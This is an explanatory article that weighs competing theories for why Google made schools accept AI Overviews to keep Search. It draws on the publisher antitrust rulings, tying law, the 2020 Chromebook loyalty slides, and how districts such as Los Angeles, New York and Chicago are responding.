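Students may also matter more than their numbers alone would imply because AI companies are competing for them. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the parents who sued, said Google saw classrooms as the perfect place to "win the AI race," with "a captive audience of millions of children." Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations bringing the case, published the quotation in its press release *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Bergman's claim is advocacy, and no court has tested it.

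According to Stanciuc, the complaint lists places where students come across Gemini, including a dedicated key on Chromebook keyboards, a button in ChromeOS, and spots inside Gmail, Docs and Classroom. A company gives its chatbot a dedicated key because it wants people to use the chatbot. Google denies the broader charge, saying in a statement to the Associated Press that it builds tools to support learning and "not maximize screen time or engagement," as ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports.

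Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, make a narrower argument in a letter quoted in the same story. They say Google is using its dominance in search to force Guided Learning onto students' computers and "leap-frog" the many other companies that offer AI tutoring. Google was behind some competitors in at least one important district. New York named five suppliers for its high school AI pilots, and Google was not among them.

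The letter overstates what Google is doing in Classroom, where a school can leave the Gemini tab off and still have Search. It is more accurate about Search itself. If Google expands its Guided Learning pilot, schools that turned Search on because teachers needed a search engine will get Google's tutor too, even if they prefer a competitor's.

### Why switch everything off, then?

The main problem for the theory that Google wants to raise AI use is that the Gemini chatbot is now off by default. If Google only wanted more students to use AI, it could have kept the on-by-default setting it introduced for Gemini in Classroom in August. Some administrators will never turn the chatbot on, which is a real loss for Google because Gemini is its main competitor to ChatGPT.

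Someone who believes the theory could reply that Google yielded to political pressure on the chatbot but not on Search, which schools find harder to refuse. That is possible, and it would explain why Google treated the products differently. But it also makes the theory harder to test, since it can now explain Google turning AI either on or off.

Districts wanted a separate switch for the AI in Search. If a district would have used that switch to turn the AI off, its students would have seen no AI in Search. Under Google's condition, the district can either turn Search on and have its students see AI Overviews, or leave Search off, in which case they still see no AI. Compared with a separate switch, the condition can only raise AI use in Search or leave it unchanged, while ordinary search use can only fall or stay the same, because some districts will leave Search off.

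Horvath's guess therefore makes sense if Google cares more about AI use than about how many students use Search. It makes less sense if an angry district also drops Google's other products, because then Google loses the chance to offer that district Gemini later.

### A slide from 2020

The claim about future customers relies heavily on a presentation that Google employees made in November 2020. It became public in January 2026 as an exhibit in a large lawsuit in which school districts, families and state attorneys general accused Google, Meta, ByteDance and Snap of making addictive products that harmed young people's mental health. The case was about social media, which for Google meant YouTube, and did not concern AI in Search.

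*Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests* (Roth, 2026) describes an internal Google presentation, according to which getting children into Google's ecosystem "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime." The presentation includes a study of how the laptop brands used in schools influence what people buy. It also suggests that YouTube in schools could create a "pipeline of future users."

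According to the most quoted line, a company that gets someone onto its operating system early wins that person's loyalty early, "and potentially for life." Rogelberg treats this as Google's own statement. Roth describes it as a quote that appears several times in the presentation, and mentions it alongside a slide highlighting a 2017 *New York Times* article about the battle to "hook students as future customers." The words probably came from someone outside Google, which makes them weaker evidence of Google's motives than they seem in *Fortune*, but whoever made the presentation probably wouldn't have repeated them if they disagreed.

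Google spokesperson Jack Malon replied that the documents "mischaracterize" the company's work. Malon said YouTube does not market directly to schools, it was responding to strong demand from educators, and administrators have full control over its use. As Roth quotes it, the reply covers the slides about YouTube but not the ones about laptops and lifelong loyalty.

Critics were making the same argument well before the presentation came out. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, compared Google's work in schools to the vending machines that Coca-Cola and Pepsi put in schools in the 1990s to create lifelong customers. Its report calls Google's school package G Suite for Education, a name Google dropped in 2021. The presentation shows that some people at Google thought about schools in much the same way as its critics did.

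The presentation is much weaker evidence about a decision made in 2026. It predates ChatGPT by two years and the public launch of AI Overviews by more than three, so it can't have been about whether schools should get Search without AI Overviews. It is heavily redacted, and it reached the public through lawyers trying to prove a case against Google. Nothing public connects the people who wrote it with the people who decided on the Search condition.

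The larger problem is that the loyalty argument seems to support the opposite policy. If Google wants children to grow up using its search engine, it should want that search engine on every school laptop, and a version without AI would be enough for that. In districts that turn down the AI, students will get used to another company's search engine at school.

The theory could still be right for either of two reasons. Google may now care more about loyalty to its AI than to its list of links, in which case students who learn to search without AI are learning a product that Google is moving away from. Or Google may expect so few districts to refuse that the lost loyalty hardly matters. Either could be true, but neither is in the 2020 presentation, so anyone who quotes the slide to explain the Search condition has to add one of these explanations.

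The slides about YouTube may be more relevant to the current dispute than the famous line. According to them, schools "often blocked" YouTube, and efforts to make it safe for schools "have yet to work." So six years before this dispute, Google had reason to know that schools will do without one of its products if they think it is bad for students.

### Saving money

José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and a former president of Goucher College, suggested another commercial reason in an email to Rogelberg. He wrote that Google and other companies seemed to be "streamlining and integrating AI," and added in parentheses, without giving figures, that this was "surely reducing internal costs."

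He is right that one version of Search is cheaper to maintain than two. But Google also pays for the computing behind each AI summary, so it would save a little every time a student got only links. Google hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether those savings would cover the cost of building and testing a separate version for schools.

The cost argument is stronger if a school version of Search would also earn very little. Google says it doesn't use K-12 students' personal information to target ads at them, so a search on a school account is probably worth much less to it than an adult's, and may be worth nothing. A manager could reject an AI-free version for those reasons without planning to push AI on children. Still, low revenue hasn't usually stopped Google before. It gives schools plenty that doesn't directly pay for itself, including its free basic package of accounts and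 software.

If cost was the reason, it is odd that Google hasn't said so. It may have kept quiet because nobody would have been pleased to hear one of the richest companies in the world say it couldn't afford to run two versions of Search.

### Collecting student data

People suspected Google of wanting students' data long before it put AI in Search. *Google Accused of Mining Children's Data Using School-Issued Laptops* (Leswing, 2015) covered a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The press release about the parents' lawsuit lists privacy among the alleged harms, along with psychological and economic ones.

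According to Google's guide to its new history and personalization settings, when a student searches on a school account with search history on, Google saves the searches, information from sites visited through Search, the AI's responses, and any images, files or recordings from the session. It can also save a general location. Students can turn history off or delete it. Administrators can stop Google from saving it only by turning Search off, because their new control over personalized recommendations does not affect history.

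AI probably makes these records more revealing. A student who asks follow-up questions in AI Mode reveals more than one who types three keywords, as Reid said of shoppers. But Google says it does not use this history to train generative AI models. Together with its rule on ad targeting, this excludes two of the most valuable uses of the data. Outsiders can't easily check whether Google follows these rules, though breaking a written promise about children's data would be a serious legal risk.

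The three members of Congress say that Google is treating students as "guinea pigs" because it admits that it is still refining Guided Learning. Google is testing the feature on students, as companies do in any pilot. That gives it a reason to want Guided Learning in some schools, but not a reason to refuse AI-free Search to the others, since it could run its tests in districts that are willing to take part.

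The data theory has the same problem as the loyalty theory. Google could save students' search history just as easily from a version of Search without AI. Under the Search condition, it will get no searches from the school accounts of a district that refuses. A company that mainly wanted children's data would try to keep Search switched on.

### What Google could lose

Bowen thought building AI into everything might work for Google in other areas. Schools are different, he said, because learning requires hard work and AI takes that work away. For that reason, many teachers are advised to use AI sparingly, perhaps to plan lessons but not to have students look things up. A search engine that answers a question before the student clicks on anything doesn't suit a classroom that follows that advice. The children's advocacy group Fairplay also expects the policy to backfire.

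There are signs that they could be right. Rubin, citing *The New York Times*, notes that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering switching to other search engines by mid-November. At the end of the month, Ortutay and colleagues found districts considering dropping all of Google's products unless the company gave them a permanent way to avoid the AI. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles schools, told a school board committee that the district is not bound to Google if the changes don't fit its priorities. The audience applauded, according to ABC News.

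The threats to leave Google are partly bargaining, since a district that says it may leave has a better chance of getting what it wants. Giving up Classroom, Docs and thousands of laptops would be slow and expensive, but changing the search engine is much easier. If districts change only the search engine, Google will lose their searches while its other products stay in their classrooms.

Google may have been trying to raise AI use and misjudged how schools would react, so the backlash doesn't rule out that motive. Its response to the backlash is better evidence of its motives. According to *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026), by late November Google had heard from mayors, senators, large districts and its own staff, more than 550 of whom had signed the petition for AI-free Search in schools. It still kept the condition, so either it expects most of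 the objectors to give in, or it is protecting something it values more than their students' searches.

If Google is counting on schools to accept AI in Search, the Los Angeles school district has already found a way to thwart it by hiding the AI Overviews. Google therefore has to run a search engine for hundreds of thousands of students who don't see the AI it wants them to use.

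## Is Google protecting a court ruling about AI Overviews?

Google has a legal reason to keep AI Overviews joined to Search, which may have contributed to the Search condition. But the ruling in its favor that Google is said to be protecting doesn't depend much on whether the two can be separated, and Google was refusing to let people turn AI Overviews off long before that ruling.

The theory comes from Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, much of it on education and ethical AI standards, and left in 2022. She told NPR that the policy could be linked to two lawsuits by publishers that Google had just defeated in Washington. By her account, the judge decided that Search and its AI are one integrated product. Letting schools turn off the AI would be evidence that the two are separable, and "that undermines the win they just had in court."

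A wish to protect the ruling would explain why Google would rather lose students' searches than let schools turn off AI Overviews, which the commercial theories don't easily explain. Those searches probably earn Google little, but a publisher that wins a federal antitrust case can collect three times its losses, and Google takes material from many publishers. It could make sense for Google to annoy some school districts to avoid even a slightly higher risk of losing to publishers.

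Pizzo left Google four years before the decision, so she is making an informed guess. NPR asked antitrust experts about the idea, and they weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss it. NPR didn't name them or give their reasons. Google did not answer NPR's question about the cases, and no public document connects the cases to the school policy. For now, the only way to test the theory is to check whether it fits the law and the dates.

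### What the publishers claimed

Chegg, which sells homework help and study materials and competes with AI Overviews for some of the same students, sued Google in 2025. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued on 12 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media files antitrust lawsuit against Google over AI content practices*. Both companies said Google used their material to write summaries that gave readers less reason to visit their websites. Penske also said its commissions from search visitors who followed its links to shops had fallen by more than a third from their peak by the end of 2024, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*.

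Google gave publishers much the same choice it has now given schools. Penske could not keep its articles out of AI Overviews and still appear normally in search results, and it said losing its place in Search would be "devastating."

The publishers' main claim was reciprocal dealing, which means supplying something only to customers who give something else in return. They said Google sent them readers only if they let it use their content for free. Godoy reported for Reuters that Chegg's complaint rested on a law against attaching that kind of condition to a sale. The publishers also accused Google of tying, the claim that matters for Pizzo's theory, and of trying to monopolize another market.

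### Why they lost

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Reuters, quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

On reciprocal dealing, Mehta found that the publishers had described no actual agreement with Google. They had expected to gain readers by letting Google copy their pages, but Mehta ruled that "an expectation is not an agreement," as quoted in Schwartz's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (2026). Mehta expressed sympathy for publishers. He also thought antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

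This reasoning does not depend on whether Search and AI Overviews are separate products. Even if Google let every school in the country turn off AI Overviews, Google and Penske would still have no agreement.

Mehta rejected the tying claims because the publishers had not shown that the products were separate, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, an article in a Japanese trade publication. The claim of attempted monopolization failed because the publishers had defined the market too vaguely, and Mehta did not consider their state-law claims. NPR wrote that the publishers' argument "hinged" on AI Overviews being a separate product, which fairly describes the tying claims but not the whole case.

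Rao (2026) notes in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that publishers had already suffered one major defeat over AI Overviews that year. On 20 March, Mehta dismissed *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Two small newspaper companies, one in Arkansas and one in Mississippi, had brought the suit. Mehta explained his view of AI Overviews at some length in his opinion.

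The newspapers' lawyers had trouble deciding what Google was tying to Search. Their complaint named news content, and a later brief named AI Overviews. Mehta suspected that they meant the Gemini chatbot, so he considered all three. He ruled that AI Overviews are an integrated feature of Search, which is the finding Pizzo has in mind. He wrote that Gemini "may very well be a separate product," but he rejected the claim about Gemini too, because the newspapers weren't buying Gemini from Google. By their own account, they gave Google news in exchange for search traffic.

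Pizzo's theory has a serious problem. Even if a school switch persuaded a court that AI Overviews are a separate product, the newspapers would be in the same position with AI Overviews as they already were with Gemini, and they would probably still lose.

It isn't clear whether Chegg or Penske has appealed. An appeals court would normally review their complaints as they stood when Mehta dismissed them, so a switch that Google introduced in 2027 would make little difference. The switch could matter more if a court let the publishers rewrite their complaints, or if someone else sued. Mehta's opinions don't bind other judges, so Google may have to argue the point again elsewhere. Google might therefore want to protect the argument even if this win is safe.

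### How tying works

Tying means supplying one product only if the customer also takes another. It is often legal. To show that it is automatically illegal, a plaintiff must prove that the two products are separate, that the seller has real power in the market for the product customers want, that it uses that power to make them take the other product, and that the arrangement shuts competitors out of a substantial amount of business in that other product.

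The usual test for separate products comes from the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*. A Louisiana hospital required surgery patients to use anesthesiologists from one firm, and Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist it had turned away, sued. The hospital said it was selling a single package. The court held that surgery and anesthesia were separate products because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, even though hardly anyone wants an operation without anesthesia. The test depends on "the character of the demand for the two items," not on how closely they work together. Hyde still lost because most patients in the area went to other hospitals and this one had too little power over them.

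Google's claim that Search and AI are "deeply integrated" doesn't help it much on this test. Surgery and anesthesia are about as integrated as two services can be. In a 1992 case about Kodak's copiers, the Supreme Court added that the products must have enough separate demand to make it efficient for a company to supply them separately.

Software complicates this because companies keep adding features that people once bought separately. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington considered Microsoft's decision to build its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. The trial judge had found separate demand, partly because many companies wanted Windows without a browser, some to keep employees off the web. Edward Felten, a computer scientist testifying for the government, had written a program to remove web browsing from Windows, but Microsoft said the program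 only hid it. School districts that use browser extensions are now in a rather similar position.

The appeals court worried that the test, by relying on customers' past buying habits, could lead courts to condemn a useful new combination of products before anyone had time to find out whether it was better. It ruled that for software of this kind, judges must weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of integration. It sent the tying claim back to be reconsidered, and the government dropped it.

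But the same court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by leaving Internet Explorer off the list of programs users could remove. This discouraged computer makers from installing a rival browser as well. A company that refuses to provide an off switch can therefore get into legal trouble even when the tying claim against it fails.

### A district as the customer

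Publishers are an awkward fit as plaintiffs in a tying case because they don't take AI Overviews from Google, but schools do. The hypothetical district that has banned generative AI, for example, could sue Google for the right to have Search without it.

The district could offer much better evidence of separate demand than the newspapers did. Mehta found it "hard to imagine" that people want one type of search result separately from Search as a whole, and he noted that the newspapers had done little more than assert that they do. The district would only have to describe its own request and the tools other districts have built to hide the summaries. It could add that DuckDuckGo already offers a search engine whose AI answers people can turn off.

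Demand for Search without AI Overviews might not be enough to show that AI Overviews are a separate product, because a customer who wants Search without one feature may just want a different version of Search. Mehta also reasoned that if AI Overviews are a separate product, then every other type of result Google shows potentially is too.

The district would have an easier time with the next two requirements. In the government's case against Google, Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company held an illegal monopoly in search. Google has also publicly confirmed the Search condition, so the district wouldn't have to infer it from the company's behavior. Google could object that the district doesn't pay for Search, but Microsoft didn't charge separately for Internet Explorer either.

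The district would have the most trouble showing harm to competition. The Supreme Court explained in *Jefferson Parish* that forcing a product on a customer who wouldn't have bought it from anyone takes no business away from competitors. A district that has banned generative AI doesn't want another company's summaries, so Google isn't taking a sale from a competitor. The district has a reasonable complaint about Google, but tying law would do little for the district because it exists mainly to protect competition.

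A district that wanted a different company's AI tutor would have a better claim, and so would that company. If Guided Learning reaches students through Search whether or not their school asked for it, the company could lose a potential customer, which is much closer to the kind of harm antitrust courts look for.

### What a switch would add

Google's own Web filter and the tools that districts have built already provide most of the evidence that a switch would supply. The Search condition has also greatly increased the evidence of demand by prompting Markey's letter and the Google employees' petition. Imposing the condition on every school therefore seems an unlikely choice if Google wanted to avoid drawing attention to the question of separate demand.

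A switch would still add evidence, because Google itself would have decided to offer it. Browser extensions show that some schools want Search without AI, but they don't show that it is efficient for Google to supply Search without AI, as the Kodak test requires. If Google offered a supported version to thousands of schools, a plaintiff could argue that Google had shown it was efficient. Pizzo is right about this much, which is a good reason not to dismiss the theory.

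Google could reasonably reply, though, that companies often let customers turn off features without making each one a separate product. Google's SafeSearch setting, for example, filters explicit images out of search results, but that doesn't make those images a separate product from Search. Google could likewise describe a setting that lets schools turn off AI Overviews as a protection for children.

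A switch would also reduce Google's legal risk in schools. If districts could have Search with or without AI, neither they nor a competing tutoring company would have a tie to challenge. But the switch would give publishers a somewhat better argument that Search and its AI are separate products. Outsiders can't easily tell which concern would matter more to Google's lawyers, so legal caution doesn't clearly favor the policy Google chose.

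### Do the dates fit?

Google has said since 2024 that people can't disable AI Overviews. Mehta ruled on Chegg and Penske later, so Google can't have adopted that position to protect the ruling. The theory looks stronger than it should because Google announced the school policy 34 days after the ruling.

The March ruling doesn't solve the problem, since it also came well after 2024. It didn't settle the matter either. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) called it a setback for Penske but not a "death knell." In May, Chegg and Penske asked for a hearing and told the court that their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways," according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Google therefore had more reason to be careful about a switch during the spring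 and summer than after it won in September. If the September ruling changed anything, it probably made a switch a little safer.

A broader version of the theory fits the dates better. The newspapers sued in 2023, before AI Overviews reached the general public, so Google has faced publishers' lawsuits for as long as it has refused to offer an off switch. Its written filings argued that AI Overviews are not a separate product. At a hearing in the Penske case, its lawyers repeatedly called them a "product improvement," according to Search Engine Journal, which relied on Jason Kint, the head of a trade group for online publishers. Google similarly told schools in November that AI Overviews were an integral part of Search.

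This consistency is weak evidence of a legal motive. Google would make the same argument in court and to schools whether its lawyers shaped the school policy or its executives simply think of AI Overviews as part of Search. Google has also held this position since 2024, so the position can't explain why it acted in November. Pressure from districts and senators explains that better. At most, the lawsuits could explain why Google responded to the pressure with a switch for all of Search.

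Google's new controls also match the distinction Mehta drew in March. Schools can refuse the Gemini chatbot, which he thought might well be a separate product, but they can't refuse AI Overviews alone. This match is weak evidence that Google is protecting the ruling, because Gemini is a separate app and any sensible set of controls would list it separately. AI Mode fits the distinction less well. Mehta stressed that AI Overviews are not a chatbot, but AI Mode holds conversations much as a chatbot does, and Google gives schools no separate switch for it either. Google is therefore either claiming more than Mehta's March reasoning supports or not following that reasoning very closely.

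The lack of documents is weaker evidence against this theory than against the others. A plan to increase AI use would probably leave presentations and sales targets that could come out in a lawsuit, as the 2020 slides did. Advice from Google's lawyers about the risks of a school switch would normally be confidential, and a court would rarely make Google hand it over, so the public may never see the proof even if Pizzo is right.

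## Does Google's hold on schools explain the policy?

Google's position in schools helps it impose terms like the Search condition, but doesn't explain why it would want to. Critics often treat Google's ability and its motive as one claim. To explain the motive, they still need one of the other theories, such as that Google wanted to raise AI use. Google's power over schools also varies by product. A district can replace Google's search engine fairly quickly, but replacing its laptops, accounts and Classroom would probably take years.

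### The accusations

On the day of the announcement, Mamdani wrote on X that Google was trying to use "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools." He added that those schools exist to serve students, "not to grow the profit margins of Big Tech," as quoted by Rubin. Mamdani had a stake in the dispute because Google's condition conflicted with the moratorium he had announced two months earlier.

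Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, made a narrower argument. She wrote that the move showed "the danger of allowing an unregulated monopolist to control an essential service," according to Alaska Native News' *Critics Hammer Google Plan to Shut Off Search Access for Schools* (2026). She also said that multiple courts had found Google liable for breaking antitrust law and that it "remains unchastened," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026). Neither remark depends on Google's motive. A school that needed Search would be in the same position even if Google imposed the condition only to save its engineers work.

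In his letter of 9 November, Markey accused Google of exploiting its dominance in school technology to get chatbots in front of children, even where schools doubted the chatbots were safe, Rubin reports. He asked whether Google would let schools switch off AI features and chatbots without losing Search. He also asked for any research on the tools' safety and their effects on students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026).

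Markey's complaint about chatbots applies to AI Mode, which comes with Search, but not to Gemini, which schools can refuse. His request for research may be more useful than his demand that Google reverse the policy, because internal studies could show what Google knew about AI Overviews in classrooms when it decided schools couldn't have Search without them.

Nearly 40 other members of Congress, led by Balint, Casar and Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the FTC on 1 December to investigate Google, according to *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026). Both agencies can require a company to hand over internal documents, and no theory of Google's motives is supported by documents about this decision.

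### What the courts have found

Khan is right about the courts. In August 2024 Judge Mehta, who later dismissed the publishers' cases, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google handled almost 90% of searches in the United States. It paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine. Mehta found that these contracts kept competitors from getting the users they needed to improve. Google has also lost a jury trial over its Play app store and a federal case over advertising technology, but none of the three cases was about schools.

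The government wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. His order, which he completed that December, runs for six years. It bans exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and limits contracts for default placement to one year. It also requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing during the appeal.

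Calling Google's search business "unregulated" is therefore an overstatement, though the word is closer to the truth for schools. Mehta's order mainly covers contracts with companies such as Apple and Samsung, not the features Google includes in the search engine it offers schools. He did extend it to Gemini because he worried that Google would carry its dominance in search into generative AI. Critics of the school policy share that worry, but the order doesn't clearly give a school district anything to enforce.

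### How much of school technology is Google's?

According to the parents' lawsuit, more than 35 million US students use Google's education products, or nearly two-thirds of the country's roughly 55 million K-12 students. This is the most useful recent figure for American schools, but the parents' lawyers have an interest in a high number, and the figure counts a student who only writes essays in Docs the same as one who works on a Chromebook all day. Google claims 150 million users for Classroom, but that total is worldwide and includes teachers, so it is little help in measuring use in the United States.

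Figures for Chromebooks are older or easy to misread. Chromebooks made up more than half of the digital devices sent to American classrooms by 2017, according to Rogelberg, but that was before districts bought laptops in large numbers during the pandemic. Rogelberg also reports that education accounted for 60% of the global Chromebook market in 2025. This means that schools buy most of the world's Chromebooks, not that 60% of school laptops are Chromebooks, so it is stronger evidence that Google depends on schools than the reverse.

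Google has a large share of the school market, but not a monopoly like the one it has in search. Microsoft sells schools a similar package, and Apple sells them laptops and tablets. A district choosing its technology from scratch would have real options. Most districts aren't, though, so Google's hold on them depends more on how hard it would be for them to leave.

### What it costs to leave

Suppose the hypothetical district that banned generative AI has 10,000 students, each with a Chromebook. If a replacement laptop costs $300, the district would need $3 million, plus the cost of setting the laptops up, to replace machines that still work. American schools had spent more than $30 billion on student laptops by 2024, according to Rogelberg, and a school board that has just bought laptops won't want to replace them over a search engine.

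The district could keep the Chromebooks and drop Classroom and Docs, since competing products run in a browser. But students sign in to school-managed Chromebooks with Google accounts, so the district would still need those. Students often use the same accounts to sign in to other companies' reading and math programs, and someone would have to reconnect each program if the district moved to another system.

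Teachers would have to move their work too. A teacher who has used Classroom for six years has assignments, comments and marking guides in it, many of which link to files in Google's storage. Most of the files can be converted, but the links and sharing permissions often break. The district would also have to train its staff on the replacement, probably in the same few days before the school year as all their other training. Google's basic package is free, so dropping it wouldn't save any money to pay for the switch.

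Schools can reduce their dependence on Google if a government does much of the work of finding and vetting a replacement. Six German states, including Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia, now let schools opt into a cloud service built on Nextcloud, an open-source alternative to products like Google's. Rudra (2026) reports in *Schools That Say No to Google's AI Will Be Saying Goodbye* that IONOS won a four-year contract to provide the service, and that the states cited the freedom to change providers in their tender. A single American district would have to find and vet a replacement itself, and would have far less to offer a supplier.

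Changing the search engine is much easier. An administrator can change the default on every managed Chromebook from the Google console that controls them, then block Google's search page with the web filter. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," Jack Kelanic, the technology chief of the Los Angeles schools, told a board committee, as Ortutay and colleagues report. The claim is technically plausible, though Kelanic had good reason to sound confident before an audience angry with Google.

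Making a new search engine work well in classrooms might take a district a few weeks. The district would have to check the search engine's privacy terms, make sure the web filter can block explicit results, and warn teachers whose worksheets include instructions to "Google" something. It wouldn't need new laptops or accounts.

Schools may also be less attached to Google Search than the public is. Default settings mattered in the government's case because most people never change them. In a school district, one administrator sets the default for thousands of students, and choosing software for them is part of the job. If that administrator switches to another search engine, Google loses all of those students' school searches at once.

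### Was the timing a coincidence?

Gonez, the Los Angeles board member who called the timing "not coincidental," also accused Google of a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage," according to Merod. Los Angeles announced its moratorium hours after New York did, and Chicago school board candidates were soon signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Google announced its policy nine weeks after the New York and Los Angeles decisions.

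Outside pressure probably brought about the new default, and it came from more than the two largest districts. In October the Frederick County school board voted 6–1 to restrict AI for students of every age, a few weeks after it had let older students try Gemini if a teacher agreed. Some members worried that teachers couldn't disable the tool on students' devices, according to TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026).

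All of this gave Google a reason to offer schools an off switch, and it did offer one. But Gonez made a stronger claim, that Google responded to the districts' refusal of AI by telling them they had to take it. The dates don't support that claim, because schools already couldn't turn off the AI in Search before the moratoriums. Common Sense Media (2026) criticized this on 15 July, seven weeks before the moratoriums, and recommended that students stop using the AI-powered search until schools could disable those features, according to The Next Web.

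Los Angeles therefore had much the same choice in July as in November. Even if Google had announced nothing, the district's ban would still have conflicted with the search engine on its laptops. Many schools had already noticed the problem and were dealing with it themselves. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of the colleagues she had met around the country had stopped students from chatting with Google's search AI on school devices.

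The new default would also be an odd way to retaliate against two districts. Google plans to apply it to schools worldwide, so it will turn off Search for thousands of schools that never complained about AI and give their administrators a reason to consider other search engines. If Google had only wanted to pressure New York and Los Angeles, it could have kept Search on everywhere and refused their requests for an exception.

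The timing also looks a little suspicious. As TechCrunch pointed out in the article that Bot Mutiny summarizes, Google made its announcement on Election Day, when American reporters and politicians were busy. If Google hoped that few people would notice, it had failed within hours. But companies also publish routine product news on busy days, so the timing is weak evidence.

Internal records could show when Google first planned to put Search behind the new switch. If the plan existed before September, the moratoriums may only have sped it up. If Google added Search to the list afterward, Gonez's suspicion would be more reasonable, though Google might still have added it because districts that had banned AI needed a way to turn it all off.

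### What districts have done

Parents in Los Angeles spoke at the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday AI Overviews had disappeared from students' search results, according to Ortutay and colleagues. The district called this a temporary suspension to keep students' experience "age-appropriate and safe." It kept Google as its search engine, even though its technology chief says it could leave overnight.

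Chicago would also most like to keep Search and remove the AI. A spokesperson said the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" AI Overviews, and would "look to other search solutions" if it couldn't offer Google Search without them. TechSpot reported in its headline that Chicago would rather lose Search than accept AI, which is fair but omits the district's preferred option.

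New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines by mid-November, but none had publicly committed to one at the start of December. New York and Chicago didn't answer when Rubin asked for comment.

Smaller districts are mostly waiting. The Three Village district on Long Island already uses a separate tool to hide the AI in Google Search, and its technology director, Deidre Rubenstrunk, worries that the district won't be able to use it under the new policy. Mongelli (2026) reports in *Google says schools must use AI or lose search* that the district was reviewing its partnership with Google in November. Francesco Ianni, superintendent of the nearby Oyster Bay-East Norwich district, said his district had received no "tangible update" from Google and that it was too early to speculate.

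Several districts are hiding the AI while trying to keep Google's links, which suggests that many value Google Search for more than convenience. If they cared only about removing AI, they could have changed search engines in November. Teachers know how to use Google and may think its results are better. No district has had to choose yet, because Google hasn't switched anything off. Hiding the AI lets districts put off the decision, but Google's rollout will force them to opt in to Search or find a replacement.

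### Where could they go?

Districts have threatened to switch to Bing or DuckDuckGo, according to *המרד נגד גוגל מתרחב* (אדלסון, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Microsoft's Bing also has AI-written answers, so switching to it wouldn't by itself satisfy a ban on generative AI. A district would have to find out whether it could turn those answers off for every student, and it would be negotiating with another large technology company that wants people to use its AI.

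DuckDuckGo fits the bans better because it lets people search without its AI features. Students could turn the AI back on, though, so a school administrator would need a way to lock the setting or allow only an AI-free version. DuckDuckGo also gets many of its links from Bing, so a district that switched from Google could avoid AI answers but would still depend on a large company's search index.

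DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, offered educators help with setup on the day of Google's announcement, according to EconoTimes. A spokesperson, Kamyl Bazbaz, later told Mongelli of "an influx of administrators reaching out to learn more about switching." Bazbaz also said that the company doesn't track how many users have installed its product. The inquiries may well be real, but the claim comes from a company that benefits from it, and asking about a search engine doesn't commit a district to switching.

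These alternatives are good enough to weaken the claim that Google can dictate terms for Search, even if they aren't as good as Google for every purpose. A seventh grader looking up the Dust Bowl needs a few reliable pages, and a school librarian can also send students to an encyclopedia or a library database. A high school student doing more specialized research might miss Google more. Google told Mongelli that administrators can set AI features by grade or group, so a district could turn on Search for older students and use an alternative for younger ones.

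### The wrong product to tie

If Google wanted to use its hold on schools to push AI, Search was a strange product to choose. Districts depend most on Chromebooks, accounts and Classroom, and Google lets them keep all of these without Gemini. It made AI compulsory only in Search, the product a district can replace most easily.

Google may have chosen Search simply because its most widely used AI was already there. It may also have expected more resistance if it made AI compulsory in Classroom, where teachers would have to work with it every day. Either explanation could be true even if Google gave little thought to its power over schools.

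The power argument is stronger for small districts than for Los Angeles. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and many have only a few people to manage all their laptops, accounts and projectors. For them, turning on Google Search takes a minute, while choosing another search engine means research, testing and questions from teachers. Switching would cost them little money, but many would stay with Google because it takes less work. If Google is counting on this, the large districts in the news are a poor guide to how many schools will accept the AI.

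Schools would find it much harder to refuse if Google applied the same rule to its other products. Kelanic told the Los Angeles committee that the district sees the policy as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite." For the rest of the suite, that is still a prediction, because administrators can turn Gemini off there. But if Google decided that AI was an integral part of Docs or Classroom, as it has with Search, no district could replace those products quickly. Khan's warning about a company that controls an essential service fits that situation better than the one schools face now.

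## What do parents and teachers object to?

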